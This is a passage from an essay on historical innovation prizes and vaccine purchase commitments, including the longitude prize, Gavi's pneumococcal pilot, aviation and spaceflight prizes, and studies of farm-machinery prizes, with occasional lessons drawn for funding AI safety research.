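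Zorina Khan, who criticised prize panels at the Washington workshop, is sceptical of innovation prizes in general. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review by Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) for the research group Rethink Priorities, quotes her judgement that three centuries of such prizes are "a cautionary tale". Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird are less critical. They think prizes may fail when funders design them badly, and note that Khan sees a possible use for prizes in tropical medicine.

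### Do prizes favour refinements?

Works in Progress concludes more specifically that prizes are best at promoting refinements to known methods. People had thought of using a clock or the moon long before 1714, and Isaac Newton called such ideas "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". The essay credits the Board's smaller development grants with most of the progress. It points out that Mayer was born nine years after the Act and sent his results to Britain only in the 1750s, after his friends repeatedly urged him to.

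The longitude case supports part of this, since the winning principles were old. But Parliament had also allowed for new ones, and at least one pair of entrants proposed one. William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton, who had lobbied for the Act, wanted to anchor ships at fixed positions and have them fire signals, so that passing sailors could use the delay between flash and sound to judge their distance from the ship. Whiston tried for decades to win a reward but never did.

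But "refinement" understates what Harrison did. H1 had two linked balances that kept it steady on a moving ship, and H4 was a kind of precision instrument that nobody in the 1750s took seriously. A sponsor who got an invention as new as H4 could hardly complain that its principle was old. One scheme with so few serious entrants also doesn't show that prizes discourage new principles, because the older ideas had a long head start and might have won under any kind of funding.

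It is also hard to tell how much of the work the reward caused. Harrison had invented some of his best components, including a pendulum that corrected for temperature changes, before he learned in London exactly what the Act required. But according to the museum, he came to London partly for the reward, and H1 followed within a few years. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) studies a wider group of chronometer inventors. It argues that the prize drew in important inventors, that progress payments helped finance research, and that patents, which the Act allowed, encouraged inventors to disclose their work. A draft with the same title (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of the payments did not systematically affect how many inventors entered or patented. The payments may therefore have mattered mainly to people who were already at work, as they did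 to Harrison.

Early chronometers were too expensive for most ships. The Board paid other clockmakers to make cheaper ones, but chronometers were not widely used until the early nineteenth century. The 1714 reward depended on accuracy and not on price or quantity, the two main terms of an advance market commitment.

### How the vaccine commitment paid

The economist Michael Kremer proposed advance market commitments in 2000 for vaccines that did not yet exist, such as one for malaria. Firms had little reason to develop these vaccines because most of the people who needed them were poor. The first trial of the idea instead targeted pneumococcus, for which firms had been selling a vaccine since 2000. Poor countries could not afford that vaccine, and the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus was killing over 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

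Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in lower-income countries, ran the pilot with $1.5 billion from its sponsors. Kudymowa and colleagues take their description of the terms from a 2020 assessment by Kremer and others. The organisers expected 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer could sign a ten-year contract to supply part of that amount at no more than $3.50 a dose. Committing to X million doses a year secured it X/200 of the fund.

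As in the version Williams describes, the manufacturer received its share as a subsidy on top of the ordinary price of each dose sold, until the money ran out. It then had to keep supplying the vaccine at or below the capped price. The countries paid part of the ordinary price under Gavi's standard rules.

A firm that promised 30 million doses a year would get 30/200 of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. With a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, it would receive up to $7 for each of the first 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply, and up to $3.50 for each of the remaining 236 million. Over ten years it could earn $1.275 billion. The higher early payments would help it recover the cost of a factory, and the cap would keep later doses affordable.

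### What the pilot delivered

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries, with enough doses to immunise more than 50 million children a year. By 2018 nearly half the target children in Gavi countries had received it, a slightly higher share than in countries outside the programme. One study estimated that, at the initial prices, the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for every $83 spent.

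Some of the children counted in these figures would have received the vaccine without the commitment. To estimate how many, Kremer and his co-authors compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi introduced over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They calculate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, people would have lost more than 12 million years of healthy life.

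If the commitment caused that entire difference, its $1.5 billion bought each healthy year for about $125, excluding the ordinary price of the doses. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the figure is $1,250. Kremer and his coauthors chose the rotavirus vaccine for comparison after ruling out five others, for reasons such as their being older products or going to older children. Those reasons are sensible, but comparing two vaccines cannot separate the effect of the commitment from their other differences. Kremer also had an interest in the result, since the commitment was his idea.

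### Criticisms and replies

Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected in 2020 that the pilot had given firms little or no reason to speed up research. A vaccine was already on sale, and other manufacturers had begun developing theirs before the scheme existed. Christopher Snyder, an economist who co-wrote the 2020 assessment, accepted this objection when Kudymowa and colleagues raised it with him. He said the organisers had deliberately chosen a late-stage product, for which the obstacle was the high cost of building enough manufacturing capacity. As of late 2022, Kudymowa and colleagues knew of no test of a purchase commitment for a product still far from ready, such as the malaria vaccine Kremer had in mind. The pilot is therefore evidence about paying firms to expand production, but it provides very little evidence about paying for research whose outcome nobody can yet describe.

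The cost drew criticism too. Donald Light, a health policy researcher, put it at $4,722 for each child saved and argued that wider use of older vaccines would save more lives for less money. Kudymowa and colleagues could not find out how he had reached that figure. Snyder agreed that polio vaccine, at a few cents a dose, is much better value on average, but thought an additional dollar might still do more good if spent on pneumococcal vaccine.

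Médecins Sans Frontières also argued that the $3.50 cap was too high because the negotiators knew too little about manufacturers' costs. Kremer and his co-authors replied that a firm might need more than its production cost to take part, since it had to build capacity and might fear that richer countries would demand the same low price. Too low an offer could have left children without the vaccine, which they considered far worse than overpaying. They conceded that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, because both original suppliers stayed when the price fell to $2.90. Even the $3.50 cap was far below the $12 or more that lower-income countries in the Americas paid outside the scheme.

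Few firms shared the money. Pfizer and GSK were the only suppliers until December 2019 and received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, which joined later at $2 a dose, received $75 million. Kremer and his co-authors see a trade-off. Having several suppliers can push down prices and protect against supply interruptions, but reserving money for latecomers gives the first firm less reason to develop a product that does not exist yet.

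The shortages are harder to defend. Pfizer and GSK built enough capacity to supply the quantities in their contracts, but those quantities were based on forecasts that proved too low. According to Médecins Sans Frontières, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, 23 countries introduced the vaccine late, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it. Kudymowa and colleagues had no chance to discuss this criticism with Snyder or another expert and left open how serious the problem was.

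### Judges, partial payment and credible promises

Maskelyne had promoted the lunar method and later tested H4 at Greenwich as a member of the Board, so Harrison had an obvious reason to doubt his fairness, whether or not he was fair. A note probably from the 1760s (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Note stating that Members of the Board of Longitude would not be*) barred commissioners from winning money for their own discoveries. This addressed their financial interest but not an astronomer's preference for astronomical methods. After Harrison's last payment, Parliament left the judges less to interpret. The Longitude Act of 1774 set out the required trials in great detail and halved the rewards, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks.

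In the vaccine scheme, countries did much of the judging by deciding whether to order. This guards against rewarding a product that meets its specification but goes unused, but sales can be a bad measure of benefit. Snyder gives the example of Ebola. A vaccine that stops an outbreak at once sells few doses, so a purchase commitment would pay its maker less than the maker of a worse vaccine that let the disease spread. For Ebola, he would prefer a fixed prize or a payment based on the harm avoided.

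The two schemes also paid in instalments for different reasons. The Board's £500 and £2,500 allowed Harrison to keep working while the judges waited for better evidence, and neither payment committed them to the full reward. Gavi paid its subsidy only as firms sold doses, so they had to finance their factories first. Pfizer and GSK could do that, unlike a self-taught clockmaker such as Harrison.

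A funder may be tempted to withhold a reward once the work is done. Harrison was 80 when he received his last payment, and he got it only with the king's support, which would have worried anyone thinking of entering the next contest. Gavi's suppliers signed contracts fixing the quantity and maximum price before they expanded production. Those contracts made Gavi's promise believable, but they also tied it to forecasts that proved too low and a price that was probably higher than necessary. A sponsor can write such a contract for a vaccine that already exists. For an early invention, such as the devices that some people want governments to buy for verifying AI agreements, the sponsor would first have to know what the product should do, how many to order and roughly what each should cost.

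## Prizes in aviation and private spaceflight, and their effect on safety

An aeroplane that failed during a prize attempt could kill its crew, a danger that trials of sea clocks did not pose. Even so, most aviation prizes went to whoever flew a route first, and sponsors let entrants decide how much danger to accept. A rare exception came in 1927, when an American charitable fund offered $100,000 for the safest aeroplane. Because it rewarded safety directly, that contest is an unusually close precedent for prizes in AI safety.

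### The race to Paris

In May 1919 Raymond Orteig, a French-born hotel owner in New York, offered $25,000 to the first pilot from an Allied country to fly nonstop between New York and Paris, in either direction. His offer, quoted in the Minnesota Historical Society's *New York-to-Paris Flight*, left all other details to the contest's organizers. The prize was worth about $440,000 in 2022 money, according to AI Impacts.

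Nobody won the Orteig Prize for eight years. Near the end of that period, several crews tried in quick succession. The French war pilot René Fonck crashed in flames while taking off in a badly overloaded aircraft, and two of his three companions died. Two American navy airmen, Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster, died in April 1927. Twelve days later, Charles Nungesser and François Coli left Paris for New York and disappeared. Another crash injured three people.

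Charles Lindbergh, a young airmail pilot backed by St. Louis businessmen, ordered his aircraft for $14,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor. He had wanted the only Bellanca of its kind, but its owners insisted on choosing the crew (Library of America, 2014). The Bellanca was also due to fly for the prize in May 1927, but a legal dispute over who would be on board grounded it. A storm had delayed everyone for a week. On the evening of 19 May the weather in New York was still bad, but reports came in that it was improving over the middle of the Atlantic, and only Lindbergh was ready to leave. He took off the next morning and flew alone for more than 30 hours, although the rules allowed a crew.

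Lindbergh won partly because he was willing to leave before the weather had cleared. A more cautious pilot who waited another day would have won nothing, however good his aircraft was. The journalist John Lardner later called Orteig's offer "homicidal in effect, if not in spirit", a judgement that Flight Safety Australia repeats.

That is a little too hard on Orteig, because pilots kept taking the same risks after he had paid. Lloyd Bertaud, whose injunction had kept the Bellanca on the ground, died over the Atlantic that September in another aircraft. *Orteig Prize*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, counts 40 pilots who attempted long ocean flights in the spring and summer of 1927, and 21 deaths. Anyone who crossed an ocean could become famous, with or without a sponsor's money. But Orteig's prize concentrated that fame on one route, and at least one businessman copied it. In August 1927 James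 Dole put up $25,000 for a race from California to Hawaii, in which seven people died. A race on a set date is harder on careful crews than a standing offer like Orteig's, because a crew that stays behind to fix a fault can't try again the next week.

### What the flight did for aviation

HeroX's *History of Challenges* cites estimates that the Orteig Prize drew $16 of investment for every dollar offered, which would be a total of $400,000. It also reports that the number of American airline passengers rose from 5,782 in 1926 to 173,405 in 1928. HeroX runs prize contests as a business, and it credits the prize with growth that had other causes. In those years the American government was paying private carriers to fly the mail, and according to EBSCO, the government provided beacons and emergency landing fields along their routes. Airlines could also use the beacons and landing fields for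 passenger flights.

The $16 figure is well above the range given by Kudymowa and colleagues, who guess that a typical large prize draws spending of 2 to 10 times its value. They also found claims that entrants and their backers spend between 2 and 50 times the prize money, but did not check them. Even an accurate ratio would include money the backers would have spent on aviation anyway.

Even without Lindbergh, someone would probably have flown from New York to France that summer. At the end of June, after Lindbergh had won the prize, Richard Byrd and his crew flew for about 40 hours, failed to find the airfield at Paris and came down in the sea off Normandy. But Byrd had also been a contender for the prize, so his flight doesn't show when someone would have made the crossing without it.

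Lindbergh had hoped to improve aviation safety. According to EBSCO, he knew that manufacturers could build safer aircraft but believed that nobody would lend them the money until flying looked like an ordinary way to travel. A solo flight across an ocean was an odd way to make flying look ordinary. Days before the flight, the columnist Gilbert Seldes acknowledged that commercial aviation's future depended much more on the elaborate company teams than on a lone pilot.

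### Human-powered flight

The Kremer Prize shows that an aviation prize need not be dangerous. In 1959, Henry Kremer offered a prize for an aircraft powered only by its pilot that could fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. Paul MacCready won £50,000 in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*, according to course notes by Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, which runs large prize contests.

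The figure of eight was a clever win condition because the pilot had to turn both left and right, which required an aircraft that could be steered. An aircraft that could barely stay up could have won on a straight course. The result was also easy for anyone to check with a stopwatch and two poles.

Human-powered aircraft have to be light and slow because a person produces so little power, and they fly close to the ground. A crash therefore tends to break the machine and spare the pilot, so a team can repair it, change something and try again, which helps when nobody knows the right design. Fonck had no such chance, because his first full attempt at the Orteig Prize destroyed the aircraft and killed half the crew. Much AI safety research is closer to the problem Kremer's prize posed, since a team can test a method on a small model in a closed laboratory as often as it can pay for the computing.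 A trial on a system that millions of people already use is closer to an Orteig attempt, because a failure could harm those people.

Kremer waited 18 years for a winner, and MacCready's aircraft had no commercial use, but that did not matter to Kremer because he only wanted to see human-powered flight achieved.

### A prize for the safest aeroplane

The mining magnate Daniel Guggenheim set up a fund in 1926 to promote aviation in the United States, and his son Harry ran it. In April 1927 the fund announced its Safe Aircraft Competition, with a first prize of $100,000 and five further prizes of $10,000 for aircraft that passed the qualifying tests. The trials would close at the end of October 1929.

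Many accidents at the time began with a stall. A wing needs air flowing smoothly over it. When an aircraft flies too slowly, the flow breaks up, the wing loses lift, and the aircraft may drop into a spin. Near the ground, the pilot has no room to recover. The organisers wanted an aircraft that would avoid such accidents even with a poor pilot. Time explained when the trials began that the aim was a foolproof plane.

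The organisers could not test safety directly, because counting accidents would have taken years and a whole fleet of each design. They instead chose measurements that should correlate with safety. Papers Past's *SAFE AVIATION*, a 1930 newspaper article supplied by the oil company Shell, lists most of the main measurements, and Time's *AERONAUTICS* gives the required top speed.

| Test | What the aircraft had to do |
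|---|---|
| Slow flight | Fly level and under control at 35 mph |
| Glide | Glide for three minutes with the engine off, at no more than 38 mph |
| Landing | Pass over a 35-foot barrier and stop within 300 feet of its base, rolling less than 100 feet |
| Take-off | Leave the ground within 300 feet and clear a 35-foot barrier 500 feet from the start |
| Stability | Fly for five minutes at 45 mph with the pilot's hands off the controls |
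| Top speed | Reach at least 110 mph |

A pilot also had to show that the aircraft would return to a steady glide after a mistake put it in an abnormal position. Aircraft that met every minimum would then compete for points.

The top speed requirement made the slow tests much harder. A wing of fixed shape and angle produces lift in proportion to the square of its speed, so at 35 mph it produces only (35/110)², or about a tenth, of its lift at 110 mph. A designer had to recover the lost lift by tilting the wing and changing its shape. Without the speed requirement, someone could have won with a huge, light wing that was very safe but useless for travel. The fund had foreseen this, and its announcement ruled out safety gains that sacrificed an aircraft's "good, practical qualities". A prize for harmless AI systems would need a similar minimum standard of usefulness, because otherwise a system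 that refused every request could win.

### The entrants and the winner

The organisers had expected over 100 entries but received 27. According to the Shell article, aircraft designers had long speculated about a foolproof plane, but their companies cared more about production and sales, and many did little more than read the rules. De Havilland and Vickers, two large British firms, withdrew because they were busy with government contracts.

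The deadline also caused trouble. The judges had expected to test aircraft throughout the two years, but the first did not arrive until August 1929, and almost all the rest came in the final month, some barely ready. Even in this contest, one entry, the Dare Safety Plane, broke up in the air before it reached the trials, killing its designer and its test pilot.

Fifteen aircraft reached Mitchel Field, on Long Island, and two completed the tests. The judges, chaired by Orville Wright, regretted that two autogiros had dropped out at the last minute. An autogiro gets its lift from a freely turning rotor, and many people then thought it would solve the dangers of flying. The Shell article concludes that the contest produced very little that was radical.

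The winner was the *Tanager*, built by the American company Curtiss. The company quickly realised it could not adapt any existing aircraft to meet the rules, and spent two years developing a new one (Visschedijk, 2025, *Curtiss 54 Tanager*). Slots along the front edge of the wings opened automatically as the aircraft neared a stall and kept air flowing over them, which added 50% to the lift. Flaps along the back edge added 33%. Because the slowest possible speed falls with the square root of the lift available, the two together would lower it by more than a quarter. Curtiss also fitted "floating" ailerons, wingtip surfaces that lined themselves up with the airflow so that the pilot could still control roll at low speed. The *Tanager* stalled at 31 mph and could land in 90 feet.

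Sources disagree about why the other finalist, from the British manufacturer Handley Page, lost. Several accounts, including the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Daniel and Harry Guggenheim*, say that it lost by a single point. But Dominion's *AIR SAFETY SCHEME* (1930), published the week of the award, reports that the aircraft failed to glide at 38 mph. If so, it never qualified, and there were no points to compare. The single-point story may have started because the aircraft failed on one "point" of the rules. However, a photograph caption reproduced in The Museum of Flight's *Handley Page H.P.39 Guggenheim aircraft* (1929) gives it a second prize of $10,000, which would be hard to explain if it had failed a qualifying test.

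### Who owned the winning idea?

The automatic slot was Handley Page's invention. Frederick Handley Page sued Curtiss in Brooklyn, claiming that it had used his patent without permission, and asked for three times the *Tanager*'s winnings, which came to $300,000 with the first prize. *Time* expected Curtiss to reply that Handley Page's aircraft infringed six Curtiss patents. A third inventor accused Handley Page of copying him. No court settled these claims.

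The dispute shows a weakness of any prize for a complete machine. By Visschedijk's figures, the slots added more lift than the flaps did, but the fund paid the company that combined them rather than the inventor of the slots. An inventor who expects this may keep an idea out of a contest, or spend the winnings on lawyers. A sponsor can reduce the problem by requiring entrants to license what they borrow before the trials begin. Safety techniques for AI models also build on one another, so a winning entry would often rely heavily on a rival's published work.

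### Did anyone fly a safer aeroplane?

Curtiss built only one *Tanager*. Time had reported that the company designed it to go straight into production, but it never did. In July 1930 the aircraft burned at Cleveland after flames from its engine set fire to the grass. Aviation Week (1930) described Curtiss-Wright, the merged company, as "still staggering" that September under its unsold stock. Handley Page also built only one of its aircraft.

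The fund might not have called this a failure, since the contest was not meant to find an aircraft for immediate general use, according to a January 1930 report in Papers Past. The Shell article says several exhibitors planned to use the principles of their entries in commercial designs, although Shell thought it hard to judge how much the contest had helped aviation.

The Centennial of Flight Commission goes much further, claiming that modern short take-off and landing aircraft, which use many devices to increase lift at low speed, began with the Guggenheim competition. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because Handley Page had already developed the automatic slot and other countries worked on slow flight for their own reasons. Flying's *The Ryan YO-51 Wowed with STOL Performance* describes an American army aircraft of 1939 with slats and large flaps, and suggests that the Storch,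 a German observation plane, may have inspired the army. The contest may still have spread knowledge of these devices, since engineers from many firms could watch them work at Mitchel Field.

Like the efficient refrigerator, the *Tanager* met its specification but did not sell. A private buyer in 1930 could not easily judge whether one aircraft was less likely to stall than another, and the prize did not oblige anyone to buy the safer design.

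### The same fund's grants

The Guggenheims spent over $2.6 million on aviation between 1925 and 1930, about 4% of it on the first prize. Most of the rest went to grants and to projects the fund ran itself, so one sponsor tried both push and pull funding for the same broad purpose in the same years.

Some of the push funding went to schools of aeronautical engineering at universities such as Caltech and MIT, and some went to research on flying in fog, where pilots who could not see the ground quickly became disoriented. The fund opened a laboratory at Mitchel Field, where engineers worked on radio navigation and used new gyroscopic instruments and an accurate altimeter. Jimmy Doolittle, an army pilot with a doctorate in engineering, made more than 100 "blind" flights there. In September 1929, while the safety contest was still open, he took off, flew and landed without being able to see out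 of his cockpit. The Centennial of Flight Commission reports that instrument flying became routine within ten years.

The fund also paid for a passenger aircraft and a weather reporting service on the route between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Weather caused no accidents on that route during the test year. The government's Weather Bureau took over the service in July 1929 and later extended it across the country.

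On this record, the push funding did more for safety than the prize. The commission's account is admiring, though, and the comparison is not entirely fair. Airlines wanted instruments that let them keep to schedule in bad weather, and could add them to aircraft they already owned. Adopting the *Tanager*'s features meant building a new aircraft. The fund had also found a public body to take over the weather service, which it had not done for the *Tanager*. If the fund had given Curtiss a grant for the same aircraft, the company might still have built only one.

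### Private spaceflight

The X Prize Foundation revived the Orteig model in the 1990s. Its prize, later named the Ansari X Prize, offered $10 million for the first privately built spaceship that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Luciano Kay, who studies innovation prizes, explains in The Conversation that the prize was ultimately meant to promote space tourism. The rules fit that goal because they required room for passengers and a ship that could fly again without being replaced or rebuilt.

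*SpaceShipOne*, designed by Burt Rutan, won in 2004. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen spent more than $20 million on it, at least twice what the prize paid, so the prize money alone could not have been his motive. Virgin Galactic, Richard Branson's company, then licensed the technology for tourism. Its larger ship broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of the pilots, and commercial flights began only in 2023.

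Two successful flights were enough to win, but they are weak evidence of safety. A ship with a 10% chance of a fatal accident on every flight would complete both flights 81% of the time. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 consecutive flights without an accident, which no sponsor could require of a small company. The same arithmetic applies to a prize for an AI system that must almost never do something harmful. Software is far cheaper to run 300 times, or even 300,000, but the tests must resemble real use.

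The foundation's next space prize had a much harder goal. The Google Lunar X Prize offered up to $30 million to private teams that could land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. It expired in 2018 without a winner. Kay points out that entry was fairly open, so the contest attracted teams that probably lacked the skills for a lunar mission. He adds that the 2008 financial crisis made it harder for them to raise money.

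The prize was probably too small, which was part of the trouble. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) advises that the further a goal lies from existing markets and abilities, the larger the prize must be. Lindbergh ordered his aircraft for little more than half of Orteig's prize. A lunar team had to pay for a rocket launch before it could learn whether its lander worked, and it had few potential customers if it lost. A larger prize might have helped, but staged payments would have addressed the shortage of cash more directly.

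### Why people entered

Kay's book on space prizes, *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives*, draws on interviews, questionnaires, documents and visits to the teams' workplaces. He found that people enter for very different reasons. A large cash prize brings press attention and more entrants, but some come to learn about the technology or find a new job, and some want to take part in a project that might change the world. People may make their motives sound nobler in an interview than they were, but Allen's spending fits the finding.

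Kay's evidence on whether prizes succeed is more limited. His earlier report covered three contests: the Ansari prize, a NASA-linked contest for lunar landers, and DARPA's driverless-vehicle contests. The IBM Center for The Business of Government describes them as "widely regarded as successful", and a sample of successes cannot show how often prizes fail. The book adds the Google Lunar X Prize, which was still running when he studied it, so its outcome was unknown.

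If entrants want fame or an interesting job as much as money, a sponsor can't make a dangerous contest much safer by offering a smaller prize. Sponsors have more control over safety through the rules. Orteig, for example, could have paid every crew that crossed the Atlantic within a certain year, which would have removed much of the reason to leave in bad weather. That would have cost him more, though, and the first crew to arrive would still have been the most famous.

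### Would it have happened anyway?

Case histories are useful for tracing a design back to a rule. Curtiss had no aircraft that could pass the low-speed tests until it built the *Tanager* for the contest, and it chose the plane's wing devices to satisfy those tests. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the *Tanager* would not have been built without the Guggenheim prize. The Shell article supports this, since it describes manufacturers as unwilling to build experimental safety aircraft until someone persuaded them.

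It doesn't follow that aircraft in general became safer sooner. The slot already existed, and without the prize a company might have combined it with flaps a few years later for the army or an airline. Similarly, the Ansari prize's two-week rule explains why a winning spaceship had to be reusable, but nobody can know whether Allen would have paid Rutan for a spaceship without the prize.

Kudymowa and colleagues warn that historical case studies of prizes are often misleading, partly because they don't compare the prize with a similar goal for which nobody had offered one. Kay adds that even the effort behind an entry is hard to count, because volunteers, part-time members and indirect investment often go unrecorded. Historians of the Orteig Prize know what Lindbergh's aircraft cost and who died, but they would need such a comparison to estimate what the prize added.

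## Statistical and experimental studies of prizes

Economists have collected data on hundreds or thousands of prizes to test whether the fields, years or contests with better rewards produced more than the others. Single case histories lack these comparisons, and short lists of famous prizes are a poor guide to how often prizes work.

### Lists of famous prizes

The summary table that AI Impacts published in August 2022 covers 18 prizes, plus an uncounted group of flying prizes from the *Daily Mail*. AI Impacts classes seven of the 18 as awarded, eleven as still running and none as failed, although failures are easy to find. The Google Lunar X Prize had expired in 2018, and nobody had claimed the Rockefeller Foundation's prize for a cheap test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Both seem to meet AI Impacts' conditions for inclusion, a well-specified goal and a sum announced beforehand.

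AI Impacts warns that its dataset is incomplete. Like the results of any quick search, it is biased toward famous prizes such as the one Lindbergh won, because a researcher with ten or twelve hours mostly finds prizes that other people have written about. Very little is written about prizes that nobody entered, so such a search is likely to miss them.

Such lists also distort estimates of how long prizes take. The seven winners took a median of eight years, based on the dates in the table and the Ansari prize's win in 2004. But that figure leaves out every contest that nobody has won. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, and 22 years later six were still open. A funder who relies on the eight-year median is being too optimistic.

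Complete records from a single institution are less encouraging. The Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in Paris in 1801, advertised prizes for particular inventions every year. According to its bulletin for 1820, it had offered 184,000 francs by then and paid out 41.6% of that. It withdrew some prizes because someone elsewhere had already solved the problem. Others attracted no worthy entries or none at all.

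In 2009, McKinsey compiled a longer modern list of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each. Kudymowa and colleagues use it to show that inducement prizes grew from 3% of the prize money before 1991 to 78% by 2007. This growth suggests that funders like inducement prizes, but it isn't evidence that the prizes work.

### XPRIZE Wildfire and partial awards

Even "awarded" can be hard to define. XPRIZE, the foundation behind the Ansari and lunar prizes, announced the results of an $11 million wildfire contest in September 2026. In one of its two tracks, a team's drones or robots had ten minutes to find and put out a dangerous fire in a 1,000-square-kilometre area of Alaska, without targeting decoys such as a barbecue.

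Nobody won the grand prize. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports from the finals that 29 teams qualified for this track and five reached the last round, but only three were left when the trials began. One of the missing teams, the Canadian company FireSwarm, had found investors and wanted to work with customers sooner. Anduril, a large American defence company, failed to detect the first two of its three test fires.

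The judges still gave the three remaining teams $3.5 million. Anduril received $2.2 million of it, including a $1 million bonus for its detectors, and AURA Foresight received $500,000 after detecting a fire within the ten minutes. In the other track, for detecting wildfires from space, five teams shared $1.05 million for strengths such as system integration and commercial viability, according to XPRIZE (2026).

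These awards total $4.55 million, or 41% of the advertised purse. The full share was probably higher, because XPRIZE had already given teams in the drone track $750,000 in January, according to PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026). PG&E, a Californian electricity and gas company, was one of the sponsors.

Listing this contest in a table as either "awarded" or "not awarded" would be misleading. FireSwarm is even harder to classify. It won no prize, but if the contest helped it find investors, the sponsors may have partly achieved their aim. FireSwarm might also have found those investors without the contest.

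Paying for a near miss is kinder to teams that have spent heavily, and it may encourage people to enter the next contest. But it means a panel of judges decides who gets paid, rather than an objective measure such as a finishing time. A team that expects judges to pay for promising parts has less reason to make the whole system work.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. These records are a much better source than a list of famous cases. They cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939, and they include the prizes that nobody won. The society announced £17,908 in money prizes and paid out £13,295, or 74%.

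The society published each list of prizes a year before the show, and its engineers tested the entries under working conditions. They ran reaping machines on farms during the harvest and measured how much force it took to pull each plough. The judges could also withhold a prize, as they did in 1877 with a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn, because none of the entries worked well enough. A year later they gave the medal to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

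Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into twelve categories and followed each category over time. They asked whether more inventors entered, and whether more people patented machines in a category, in years when the society offered more money or medals. They counted patents by all inventors in a category, including those who never entered.

A comparison like this can mislead if the society offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, because patents would have risen without any prize. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the society followed a fixed three-year rotation, with prizes for tillage and drainage machines one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Invention in each field is unlikely to have followed the same cycle, so the rotation works a little like an experiment, although nobody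 assigned the prizes at random.

The estimates below come from separate calculations for money and medals. The patent columns cover only the years of the rotation. "Renewed" patents are those whose owners paid £50 after three years to keep them, which suggests that the patents were worth something.

| Change in what the society offered | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–72 | Renewed patents, 1856–72 |
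|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much money | +7% | less than +1% | no clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +16% | +23% |

The society often offered money and a gold medal for the same kind of machine, so their effects are hard to separate. When Brunt and colleagues control for the money, the gold medal's effect on patents falls to 12%, and its effects on entrants and on renewed patents are no longer statistically significant. The gold medal results also depend on only 16 medals announced over the whole period.

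Over the full century, neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents. Brunt and colleagues trust the estimates from the rotation years more because in other years the society may have chosen fields where inventors were already busy, which would exaggerate the effect. But the estimates for the other years were lower, so that bias can't explain the difference. The rotation may have worked better because it gave inventors more notice. Or the society may have chosen neglected fields when it was free to choose, which would hide a real effect.

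### New inventions, or the same ones at a different time?

A prize for ploughs adds little if it only draws inventors away from reapers. Brunt and colleagues checked for such shifts by tracking people who entered more than once. Of 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those moved to a different category. Entrants were not clearly more likely to move into a category when it had a prize. People who never entered the competitions also patented more when the society offered a gold medal in their field, perhaps because they learned from the medal where farmers wanted better machines.

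This is unusually direct evidence on additionality, but it leaves open two other explanations, which Brunt and colleagues acknowledge. One is that inventors may have changed when they patented, since they knew from the rotation when each group of machines would have its turn. Someone with a new reaper could wait a year or two and patent it in time for the right show, which would raise that year's count without adding any inventions.

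The other explanation is that inventors patented more of what they made. Rivals could copy a machine they saw at a public show, and under an Act of 1851 an inventor who exhibited an unpatented machine had to apply within six months of the show to keep the right to a patent. Some of the rise in patents may therefore be due to this deadline. The study also understates the prizes' effect in some ways, because fewer than a fifth of entries led to a patent and it misses anything the prizes inspired in later years.

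### Why medals did better than money

Medals served as advertising because they let manufacturers show farmers that the society's engineers had tested and approved a machine. The resulting sales could be worth far more than the cash prize, which was about a third of the price of a single winning machine. In 1848 the manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses.

Doubling the number of money prizes attracted 23% more entrants, while raising their average value without changing their number attracted slightly fewer. Entrants seem to have cared much more about winning something than about how much they won.

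Brunt and colleagues suggest that sponsors of multimillion-dollar prizes could learn from this. The lesson is limited because the average money prize was about £50. A prize large enough to pay for the work might change people's plans even if doubling one that covers a fraction of the costs would not. Gold medals were also rare, so the awards in the table aren't directly comparable.

Farmers trusted the society's medal because of its trials. These cost about £2,000 a year in 1878, while the society's money prizes averaged less than £150 a show over the century. To give a medal similar prestige, the sponsor of a new AI safety prize would first have to pay for tests that researchers and AI companies took seriously.

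Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, found that honours can also affect later work when nobody has set a goal in advance. They studied the Great Exhibition of 1851 at the Crystal Palace in London, where juries gave awards to some of the technologies on show. Afterwards, American patenting in the winning technologies rose by 40% compared with other exhibits. They allowed for earlier trends in each technology, so the increase is not simply due to awards going to fields that were already growing.

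Moser and Nicholas also looked at technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*. The comparison suggests that awards worked largely by drawing other inventors' attention to a promising field. If so, a funder might get some of the benefit by publicising good research without running a contest.

### Did the judges pick the best inventions?

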